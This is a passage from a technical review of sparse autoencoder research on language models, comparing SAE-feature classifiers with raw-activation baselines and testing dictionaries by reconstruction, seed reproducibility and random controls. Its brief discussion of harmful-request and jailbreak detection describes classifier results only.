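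Which of them training produces depends on the penalty. An L2 penalty favours the even split, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is the same for all three, so the result depends on details of the training software. A statement such as "the insults feature contributed 1.0" therefore partly reflects how the analyst set up the regression.

Exact duplicates are unusual, but even without them, many different weights on a large dictionary's features can give the same predictions on the training texts. With $p$ features and $n$ training texts, there are at least $p - n$ independent ways to change the weights without changing any of these predictions. For 131,072 features and 5,000 texts, that is at least 126,072. Pooling adds to the problem, because features that never fire on the same token may often fire in the same comment.

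Gallifant and colleagues compared the 20 most important features in the full classifier with the 20 that had the largest mean differences, for 9B-IT at layer 31. The two lists overlapped little, and the overlap shrank as the amount of training data grew. They attribute this to the full classifier learning its features under supervision. Correlation between features would also reduce the overlap, because mean difference scores each feature separately and would select both "insults" and "idiot", while a regression weighs them together and may use only one.

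An analyst can check how much an explanation depends on such choices by retraining the classifier on different samples of the data and with different penalties. If weight shifts between "insults" and "idiot" while their combined weight stays near 2.0, it is safer to report the pair as one reason.

### Predicting a larger model's mistakes

Gallifant and colleagues tested whether features could predict a language model's own decisions. They had 9B-IT answer factual questions, some with a helpful passage, some with a misleading one and some with none. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers. They then ran the questions through all three Gemma models and trained a logistic regression on each model's binary features to predict whether 9B-IT had answered correctly.

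The F1 score was above 0.8 with the right passage and fell by about 20% when the researchers swapped in the wrong one. Features from the 2B model did nearly as well as 9B-IT's own, and sometimes better. The researchers see this as promising for oversight, since a small model could warn that a larger one is likely to be wrong.

The classifier's accuracy is enough to justify using it as a warning system. It fails as an explanation because the 2B model's features were not part of the computation that produced the answers. The features can predict the result because both models receive the same question. For example, if a question concerns an obscure person, a feature for rare names may fire in the small model, and the large model may answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The question causes both the activation and the error, which don't affect each other.

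The same could be true of 9B-IT's own features. A rare-names feature inside 9B-IT might influence its answer, or it might fire when the model fails but have no effect on the answer. The classifier would get the same score in either case, so predictive success does not show whether a feature took part in the computation.

When the models were given the right passage, the classifier's top features at the middle layer included "currency symbols and monetary values" in the 2B model, "cooking-related terms and ingredients" in the 9B model and "contact information and email addresses" in 9B-IT. It is hard to see why any of these would make a model right or wrong about a fact. The features may separate easy from hard kinds of question in this dataset, or the labels may be wrong.

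### Stronger baselines on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features add anything to the methods an analyst already has. They collected 113 binary classification tasks, such as recognizing ungrammatical sentences, happy tweets or the names of basketball players. They took the 9B Gemma model's layer 20 activations at the last token of each text and encoded them with Gemma Scope SAEs. They then kept the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

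They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text from the positive class than to a random text from the negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best classifier for each dataset on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data, because reporting the best test score from many classifiers would favour whichever method had the most attempts. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE classifiers added. With plenty of balanced training data, SAE classifiers did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding a classifier can lower the average because it sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

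They had expected SAE features to help most when the training data were poor, since a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these conditions gave SAE features an advantage on average. They repeated their core experiments with Llama 3.1 and compared eight SAE designs on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs did slightly better with plentiful data, but the trend was not statistically significant.

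SAE features also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, the classifier had to recognize the phrase "living room" in English and then in French translation. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, where the phrase did not activate it. Features tied to one language may also explain some of Gallifant and colleagues' results. Their 9B toxicity classifier scored 0.59 on Chinese comments when trained on English comments and 0.86 when trained on Chinese ones. By their overlap measure, the English and Chinese classifiers shared about two of their 20 most important features.

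Reading only the last token might have put the SAE features at a disadvantage. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight benefit from SAE features on a dataset about biological weapons, using each feature's maximum activation over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled features this way on a subset of their datasets, SAE classifiers beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% without pooling.

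They then built a baseline that could also use every token. It computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s\cdot q}},$$

where $h_t$ is the raw activation vector at token $t$. The learned vector $v$ gives each token a score, and the learned vector $q$ decides how much each token's score counts. With this baseline among the options, SAE classifiers won 8.7% of the time. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper gives the number of datasets as 60, so each rests on only a few cases.

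One of these datasets tests hate speech detection. With only the last token, the AUC was 0.72 for raw activations and 0.67 for SAE features. Pooling over the whole comment raised the AUC to 0.81 for raw activations and as much as 0.79 for SAE features. Gallifant and colleagues pooled only the SAE features, which makes them look better than raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues make the same criticism of the earlier paper. They also tried binarizing features and found that it did not significantly help. They had been more hopeful at first, but *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

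### What the best features turned out to track

They also identified the best single feature for each dataset and compared its automatic label with the task. Some labels fit, but others were wrong even though the feature worked. For example, the best feature for recognizing places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

In other cases, the feature responded to an incidental property of the data. A feature labeled as mathematical or programming notation classified news articles by topic with an AUC of 0.99. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to the length of the texts, so an explanation based on the label would make no sense even when the classifier was right.

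Such features are useful for finding faults in a dataset. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 and fired mostly on punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts in the dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another feature fires on ungrammatical sentences, and its activations conflicted with many of the labels in CoLA, a standard test of grammar. Based on votes by three language models on 1,000 CoLA sentences, an estimated 25% of the labels were wrong.

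A plain logistic regression could expose the same faults. When the researchers ran the regression for detecting AI-written text over millions of tokens of unrelated text, its highest scores were also on punctuation. They say SAEs still have two advantages: public websites already supply labeled features, and an SAE splits a classifier's evidence into several parts that an analyst can inspect separately.

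### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a user is asking 9B-IT for something harmful, whether or not the model complies. They added jailbreak text to some harmful requests. They made other requests harmless by wrapping them in instructions, such as to count the words in the request. A feature that fires on dangerous subjects would fire on both the harmful and the harmless requests, so it could not distinguish them on its own.

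They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had not appeared in training. They expected a classifier trained on a few SAE features to do better on these prompts than one trained on raw activations, which has more opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

Instead, a linear classifier on raw activations generalized better, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature was enough even to fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE classifier was almost perfect on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

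Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error, the part of each activation vector that has no features or labels. On familiar test prompts, a linear classifier that Smith and colleagues trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 below one trained on raw activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 below. The error was therefore useful for recognizing new kinds of harmful requests.

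This does not fully explain why the small sets of features did worse. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, or that it does but the SAE failed to learn those concepts cleanly. They also point out that accidental patterns can have their own features, and nothing ensures that a sparse classifier uses the right ones. They think a mixture of these causes is most likely.

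An early version of their data contained one such pattern. Only the harmless source included questions, so a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. They fixed the data before the main comparison, so the raw-activation classifier benefited from a correction prompted by SAE features. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear classifiers alone, though they accept that the method of Kantamneni and colleagues might have revealed it. Their findings, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to make research on improving SAEs a lower priority.

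### Why the results differ

The three studies used SAEs from the same family, and two used the same model and layer, but they set up the comparison differently.

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mostly safety-related text classification | 113 varied datasets | Harmful intent |
| Features in the main classifier | All, binary | 16 or 128, with strengths | 1 to 50, with strengths |
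| Tokens the SAE classifier uses | All | Last, with all in a follow-up | All, or one fixed token |
| Tokens the raw-activation baseline uses | Last | Last, with all in a follow-up | All, or one fixed token |
| Score | Macro F1 | AUC | AUC |
| Result for SAE features | Ahead overall, level in one set of toxicity results | No consistent gain | Behind, mainly on unfamiliar prompts |

The number of tokens is probably the most important difference, given how much SAE features gained from pooling and how much of that gain remained once the baseline could pool too. But its effect depends on the task. Smith and colleagues found only a small benefit from pooling, and classifiers that used the marker at the end of the user's message did about as well. They suspect the model gathers information about the request at that point. A plain comment with no such marker may have no single token that summarizes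 the whole text.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers improved when allowed more features, so limiting them to 128 may have reduced accuracy somewhat compared with using the full dictionary. F1 depends on the probability at which the classifier starts to flag a comment, while AUC depends only on how it ranks the comments. A classifier that ranks comments well but flags too few of them can therefore have a high AUC and a poor F1.

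Gallifant and colleagues mention feature selection and the choice of task as possible reasons for the disagreement. The most informative experiment would be to train their full binary classifier and a pooled raw-activation baseline on the same toxic comments. On present evidence, binary SAE features can classify text well, but there is little reason to think they do so better than the activations they are computed from.

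A small loss of accuracy would leave the SAE classifier's explanations just as exact, but it would affect whether anyone used the classifier. If a platform instead chooses a classifier built on raw activations because it catches more harmful requests, the SAE classifier's weights explain the decisions of a system the platform doesn't run.

### Using features to find unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that these comparisons all start from a concept someone has already named. An analyst with examples of toxic and harmless comments can train a classifier directly on raw activations. The SAE computes its features from those activations, so it can lose information but can't add any. The paper argues that SAEs are more valuable when nobody knows in advance which concept matters, because an SAE's dictionary supplies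 thousands of candidate concepts to search.

Losing information does not by itself make a classifier worse, because a simpler representation can be easier to learn from. For this reason, Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help when data is scarce. The experiments contradicted this expectation, and the lost information may explain why.

The main example in Peng and colleagues' paper is HypotheSAEs, a method the same five researchers published in 2025. It looks for properties of a text that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. An existing model turns each headline into an embedding, a single vector for the whole text, so there are no tokens to pool. An SAE then turns the embedding into a list of active features, and a regression selects the features that best predict clicks. LASSO, for example, does this with an L1 penalty that sets most weights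 to zero. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how, for each selected feature, a language model compares headlines with high activations to headlines with none and writes a hypothesis in words.

A hypothesis might be, for example, that headlines about protest get more clicks. Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including topic models and direct prompting of a language model, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

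The researcher can then test the hypothesis without the SAE. People or a language model mark which headlines are about protest, and the researcher checks whether those headlines got more clicks. The hypothesis can be correct even if the feature missed half of the protest headlines, and if the feature's label was wrong, the check will probably reveal it. In content moderation, a feature that missed half of the cases would let them through. This is why Peng and colleagues think unreliable features do less harm in discovery than in detection.

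The check must use headlines that were not part of the search. Among 1,000 features with no real connection to clicks, about 50 will pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines the search for hypotheses with formal statistical tests. Associations can also be real but uninteresting. For example, protest headlines might get more clicks only because they appear mostly on the front page. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* lets researchers specify such factors and account for them when selecting features.

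*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same approach to compare language models' responses. One resulting hypothesis is that xAI's Grok-4 asks users for additional context or detail more often than OpenAI's GPT-5, which a reader can verify by counting such requests in the responses.

The division between known and unknown concepts does not fully determine when SAEs are useful. Finding an unexpected fault in a dataset is also a form of discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on this task without an SAE. Peng and colleagues have also softened their position. In the title of their first version, they advised researchers not to use SAEs to act on known concepts. They dropped this advice from the version published in 2026, which cites newer work in which SAEs do better on such tasks.

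In the headline example, the features come from an embedding model that did not influence anyone's decision to click, just as the 2B Gemma model did not influence the larger model's answers. They provide a guess about readers, which a newspaper could test by showing two versions of the same headline to different people.

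## Tests of the whole dictionary: reconstruction, retraining and random controls

Features computed from Gemma's own activations are closer to its decisions than features from a separate embedding model. But a list of active features can account for Gemma's answer only if it captures the information that Gemma's later layers use, and some of that information could be in the reconstruction error. Researchers have also tested whether a second SAE finds the same features, and whether an SAE produces equally convincing features from an untrained network.

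### Running the model on the reconstruction

In a replacement test, an analyst replaces $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat h$ at one layer of the language model. The usual measure is the model's loss, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. One extra bit of loss means the model typically assigned half as much probability to the actual next token.

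Many studies convert this into a score called loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the analyst sets the whole activation vector to zero. This raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores close to 1. For example, if the loss is 4 bits originally, 14 with zeros and 4.5 with the reconstruction, the score is 0.95. Yet with the reconstruction, the model typically gives the right token only about 70% of its original probability.

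In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) report the losses themselves. They tested published SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on 32-token pieces of web text. On each token they kept only the features with the largest values (64 in the Llama results below), regardless of the rule the SAE normally uses. To keep the loss finite, they averaged the model's predictions with uniform guessing, so even a perfect prediction has a loss of about one bit.

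| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Original loss (bits) | Loss on the reconstruction (bits) | Most likely next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.29 | 15.72 | 1% |
| 12 | 5.29 | 12.13 | 15% |
| 20 | 5.29 | 8.73 | 36% |
| 30 | 5.29 | 6.21 | 67% |

Uniform guessing would give a loss of 16.97 bits, so the reconstruction at layer 4 leaves the model little better than guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that early layers do worse because their reconstructions are less accurate and because later layers amplify the error, sometimes within one or two layers. Errors introduced late in the network hardly grow. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small, so this is not a general rule. The limit of 64 features may also explain part of the damage if an SAE normally uses more.

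One example is a short deduction about whether an enzyme is insoluble. Llama's next token is "insol", the start of "insoluble". When the model runs on the layer 24 reconstruction, it outputs "a" instead. One of the three top features at that layer has a decoder direction that promotes the tokens "sol", "dissolve" and "soluble". All the listed features together were not enough to produce Llama's answer, even though a reader who saw this one on the list would probably accept it as the reason.

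### A certificate for the reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also derive a guarantee for new text. They first run 2.24 million tokens of calibration text through the SAE and collect every feature that is among the largest on at least one token. This set is the pool, $G$. They then prove that

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta.$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss on new text. The proxy risk $R(h_G)$ is its expected loss on a reconstruction that uses only features from the pool. The reconstruction gap $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average absolute difference between the original loss on a text and the loss on the full reconstruction. The support mismatch $\eta$ is the probability that the full reconstruction of a new text uses a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Restricting the SAE to the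 pool changes the reconstruction only for such texts, and it changes their loss by at most $\Delta$, which gives the last term.

At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the measured values give

$$6.21 + 0.92 + 16.97 \times 0.0029 \approx 7.17 \text{ bits}.$$

These values come from a sample, so the certificate adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 test texts, the certificate is 7.92 bits. A stricter version adds a larger margin so that the limit on the proxy risk holds for every pool of the same size at once. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss from uniform guessing. The table shows the first sample size at which the stricter certificate was informative.

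| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the SAE | 24,576 | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Original loss (bits) | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Loss on the pool's reconstruction | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Certificate | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Stricter certificate | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |
| Test texts | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |

This is a lenient standard. At layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the stricter certificate also passes with 450,000 test texts, even though the reconstruction changes the most likely next token 64% of the time. The reconstruction gap and the share of unchanged predictions are more useful for judging an SAE than whether the certificate passes. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing Llama directly gives a tighter limit on its loss, but they designed the certificate to check whether the features together preserve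 enough of the model's behaviour.

They state that it does not extend to the "semantic or causal interpretability of individual features". The test uses only the sum of the features' contributions, and different sets of features can have the same sum. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, one dictionary has separate features for properties A and B. A second dictionary has features for "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B together", and the last one's direction is the sum of the directions for A and B. Both dictionaries rebuild every vector equally well, so they get the same score on any replacement test.

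Suppose A is an insult and B is second-person address. For "You are an idiot", the first dictionary turns on two features, while the second turns on only the combined feature. A sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, just as it favours absorption.

### What the error may contain

At layer 30, using the reconstruction raised Llama's loss by about 0.9 bits, so what it left out (the SAE's error and any features beyond the 64 kept) contained information that the last layers use. We can't tell from the loss what that information is. Smith and colleagues found that the error helped to recognize unfamiliar harmful requests, so it can matter for the decisions a moderator cares about.

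Some of the error may come from properties too rare to get a feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and average number of active ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in its decoder.

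In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A dictionary can therefore rebuild most of an activation vector and still have no feature for a rare kind of threat.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem because its data had barely enough dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem requires about $K \log(N/K)$ dimensions when $K$ of $N$ features are active. With 20 of 3,200 features active, that is about 101, and the data had 100. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 have 73,728 features and work in 2,304 dimensions, but with 160 features active, the same rule requires only about 980.

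The error can also contain properties that the SAE has features for, if the encoder leaves those features off or underestimates their strength. Other properties may not fit the SAE's form. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention research by Engels and colleagues suggesting that some of a model's features are irreducibly nonlinear. An SAE can only approximate such features by adding up fixed directions, and the error includes whatever the approximation misses.

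An average loss over web text is weak evidence of how well the SAE performs on one comment, so an analyst explaining a particular verdict can run the replacement test on that comment. If Gemma's verdict changes, the list of active features is incomplete as an explanation, however good the SAE's average score is. If the verdict stays the same, the features together preserve enough to produce it, although most of them may be irrelevant.

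### Training the SAE again

A random seed determines an SAE's starting weights. If SAEs discover the features that a model really uses, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn largely the same features.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on activations from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. Because feature numbering is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair the two SAEs' features one-to-one, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the features once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

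By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

A shared feature may still differ between the two SAEs. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.7, one accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. The two features could also fire on somewhat different tokens.

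Features without a match had lower label scores on average, but many had good labels. In one pair with a similarity of only 0.27, the feature from the first SAE fires on definite articles and other words common in legal text, and its label scored 0.91 in a detection test. Its partner in the second SAE has a label about punctuation and short connecting words, and that label scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs to show that a feature with a convincing label can be missing from another SAE.

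TopK SAEs shared fewer features with each other than Gated SAEs or ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similar features in two of these SAEs are therefore weaker evidence that the features come from Gemma itself.

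### The same region, divided differently

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 features, and the encoder weights did not have to match.

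Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. To allow for this difference, they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the reconstruction. Removing the stable features still damaged GPT-2's predictions much more. Because they removed features in large groups, a particular stable feature could still be irrelevant to a particular answer.

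The labels also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. An analyst therefore has more reason to check whether another SAE finds a feature if its label describes a fragment of a word.

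But the unstable features had some structure. Their decoder directions occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and these dimensions were similar across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different SAEs often learn different directions within the same region of the activation space.

An invented example in three dimensions shows how this can happen.

| | Decoder directions | Activations for the vector (1, 4, 1) |
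|---|---|---|
| First SAE | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 1, 4, 1 |
| Second SAE | (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 | 3, 3, 0 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the vector exactly. But the highest similarity between any direction in the first and any direction in the second is 0.67, so by the usual standard they share no features. They also differ in how many features are active.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling the features from several SAEs, removing near duplicates and using the most reproducible ones as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. In a related experiment, further training made some features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

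The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one ReLU SAE on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, increasing the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens barely improved reconstruction, raising the loss-recovered score from 0.993 to 0.995.

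By Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature, however, ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million tokens shared only 28% of their features with the full-data version, and those trained on 50 million shared 47%. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share rose from 2% to 29%. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that researchers check reproducibility directly when they draw conclusions about individual features.

These percentages may be too favourable. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index number in both SAEs. With more than 16,000 features, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. If they did, changing the seed as well would probably have lowered the overlap further.

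### Are there atomic features?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs have more in common than these comparisons suggest. They assume that a model represents a text $x$ as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where $M$ is the number of "atomic" features, at most $K$ of them are active on any text, and their directions $a_i$ are distinct enough for the activations to be recoverable from $f(x)$. If the texts are varied enough, they prove that no other such dictionary can describe every text exactly while using fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many active ones for some texts.

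A real SAE has room for only some of the atoms and rebuilds the vector only approximately. For this case they prove what they call the recovery principle. Suppose a dictionary has $m$ features and close to the lowest possible error. It will contain a good match for atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of texts on which the atom is active and $C$ is a constant. The sum adds up the shares for all atoms that are not among the $m$ most common. As a dictionary grows, this sum shrinks, so the SAE should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The principle also requires that atoms do not always occur together and that the SAE's limit on active features matches $K$.

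If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$, the theorem guarantees recovery of only about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ atoms for a dictionary with 4,096 features, up to a constant factor. The paper's simulations recovered many more.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory on two embedding models, training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, about 70% of the decoder directions had a match in every larger SAE, with a similarity threshold of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, the directions found by principal component analysis, which are those along which the data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases.

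Some general features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones. A feature for the prefix "a", for example, stopped firing on many of the right inputs as the dictionary grew, because more specific features, such as one for "ab", took over. It recovered in still larger SAEs. The dip vanished when the medium-sized SAEs had as many active features as the largest ones, so too tight a limit on active features may have caused it. Allowing more active features may therefore reduce this kind of absorption, at least in embedding models.

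These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. About 70% of 4,096 features is roughly 2,900, or 2% of the features in the largest SAE. Common features could persist at every size while most of the rarer features in a large dictionary still depend on the seed. The main experiments also varied the dictionary's size and training text, so they do not isolate the effect of the seed. Persistent features do not prove that atoms exist, since the theory assumes them.

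### Explanations that name a feature another SAE lacks

Suppose feature 4021, labeled "insults", is active on a comment, but a second SAE for the same layer has no similar feature. Whether this undermines an explanation that cites feature 4021 depends on what the feature is supposed to explain.

The explanation still correctly describes a classifier trained on the first SAE, because the classifier's sum does not involve the second SAE. Feature 4021 can also remain a good detector of insults in the text, because its precision and sensitivity do not depend on any other SAE.

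Gemma has no unit numbered 4021, so a claim that feature 4021 affected Gemma's answer can mean at most that the part of the activation vector along the feature's decoder direction affected it. That could be true even if no other SAE uses the same direction. If a second SAE lacks that direction, it may have missed a real but rare property, or it may divide the same region differently. The first SAE's feature may also be an accident of training.

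An analyst can check whether a few features in the second SAE add up to nearly the same direction as the original feature. If they do, it is safer to report that the comment activated this group than to name a single feature as the reason. If they don't, the feature may still matter, but the analyst should say that it comes from one particular SAE. Paulo and Belrose, like Barez and colleagues, regard a whole dictionary as one useful decomposition, not a complete list of what a model uses.

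### Random networks

A feature that every SAE finds may still come from the text rather than from anything the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the overall scale of each weight matrix. In another they kept the trained input vector for each token and randomized everything else.

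A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE, and the labels were scored by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A further control gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. Normally, a token gets the same starting vector wherever it appears, and random layers preserve much of the difference between tokens. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on the word "idiot" even in a random network. The feature's label would be accurate, and its firing would show that the comment contains the word, but the feature could not explain a judgement about insults because the network has not learned to make one.

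Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, later layers had features that fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Features that do not depend on a particular word are therefore better evidence that the network learned something, although firing on many words does not make a feature abstract.

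Other evidence favours SAEs more. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automatic label scores clearly separated trained from random networks with one layer. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random networks when the models were small. They cite another study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random ones, and suggest that language is different because its concepts are already sparse in the input. They also accept that some SAE features clearly come from learned computation, and that an SAE on a random network might faithfully describe the simple computation it performs. They object to treating a high average label score as evidence of learned features.

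### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They tried three designs:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns how to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and fixed, while the thresholds and decoder directions can change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

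They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found meaningful features, the ordinary SAEs should do much better on them, but the paper's main comparison shows only small differences.

| Test | Random baselines | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifiers using a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
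| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests may be necessary but are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They also found that the decoder directions in ordinary SAEs stay close to their random starting points while the loss falls quickly and then levels off. This could help explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different features.

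None of the baselines is entirely random, though. Even with a frozen decoder, the encoder learns when each feature should fire, so the features can still have clear labels. With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given property typically has a similarity of only about 0.09 to it. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.8 limit lets that direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which can raise the similarity to about 0.67, just below the 0.7 that counts as a match between SAEs. A strong result for the soft-frozen decoder could therefore mean that a modest amount of learning is enough to do well on the tests, rather than that random directions are enough.

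The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for judging whether a firing means anything. Its random weights determine which activation vectors score highest for each feature, and training can change only the firing threshold. Korznikov and colleagues report that this design also stayed competitive with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. An analyst who cites a well-labeled firing as evidence of what the model learned should therefore show that frozen-encoder features do worse on the same task.

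In another control, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the activation values on every token but assigned them to different features, using the same random reshuffling throughout. The reconstruction gap rose sharply in all three language models, so reconstruction depends on which features are active and not only on how many. But they point out that a dictionary with no interpretable features could be just as sensitive to reshuffling. Reshuffling would probably also widen the gap for a dictionary with a frozen random decoder, because its encoder has learned when to use each random direction.

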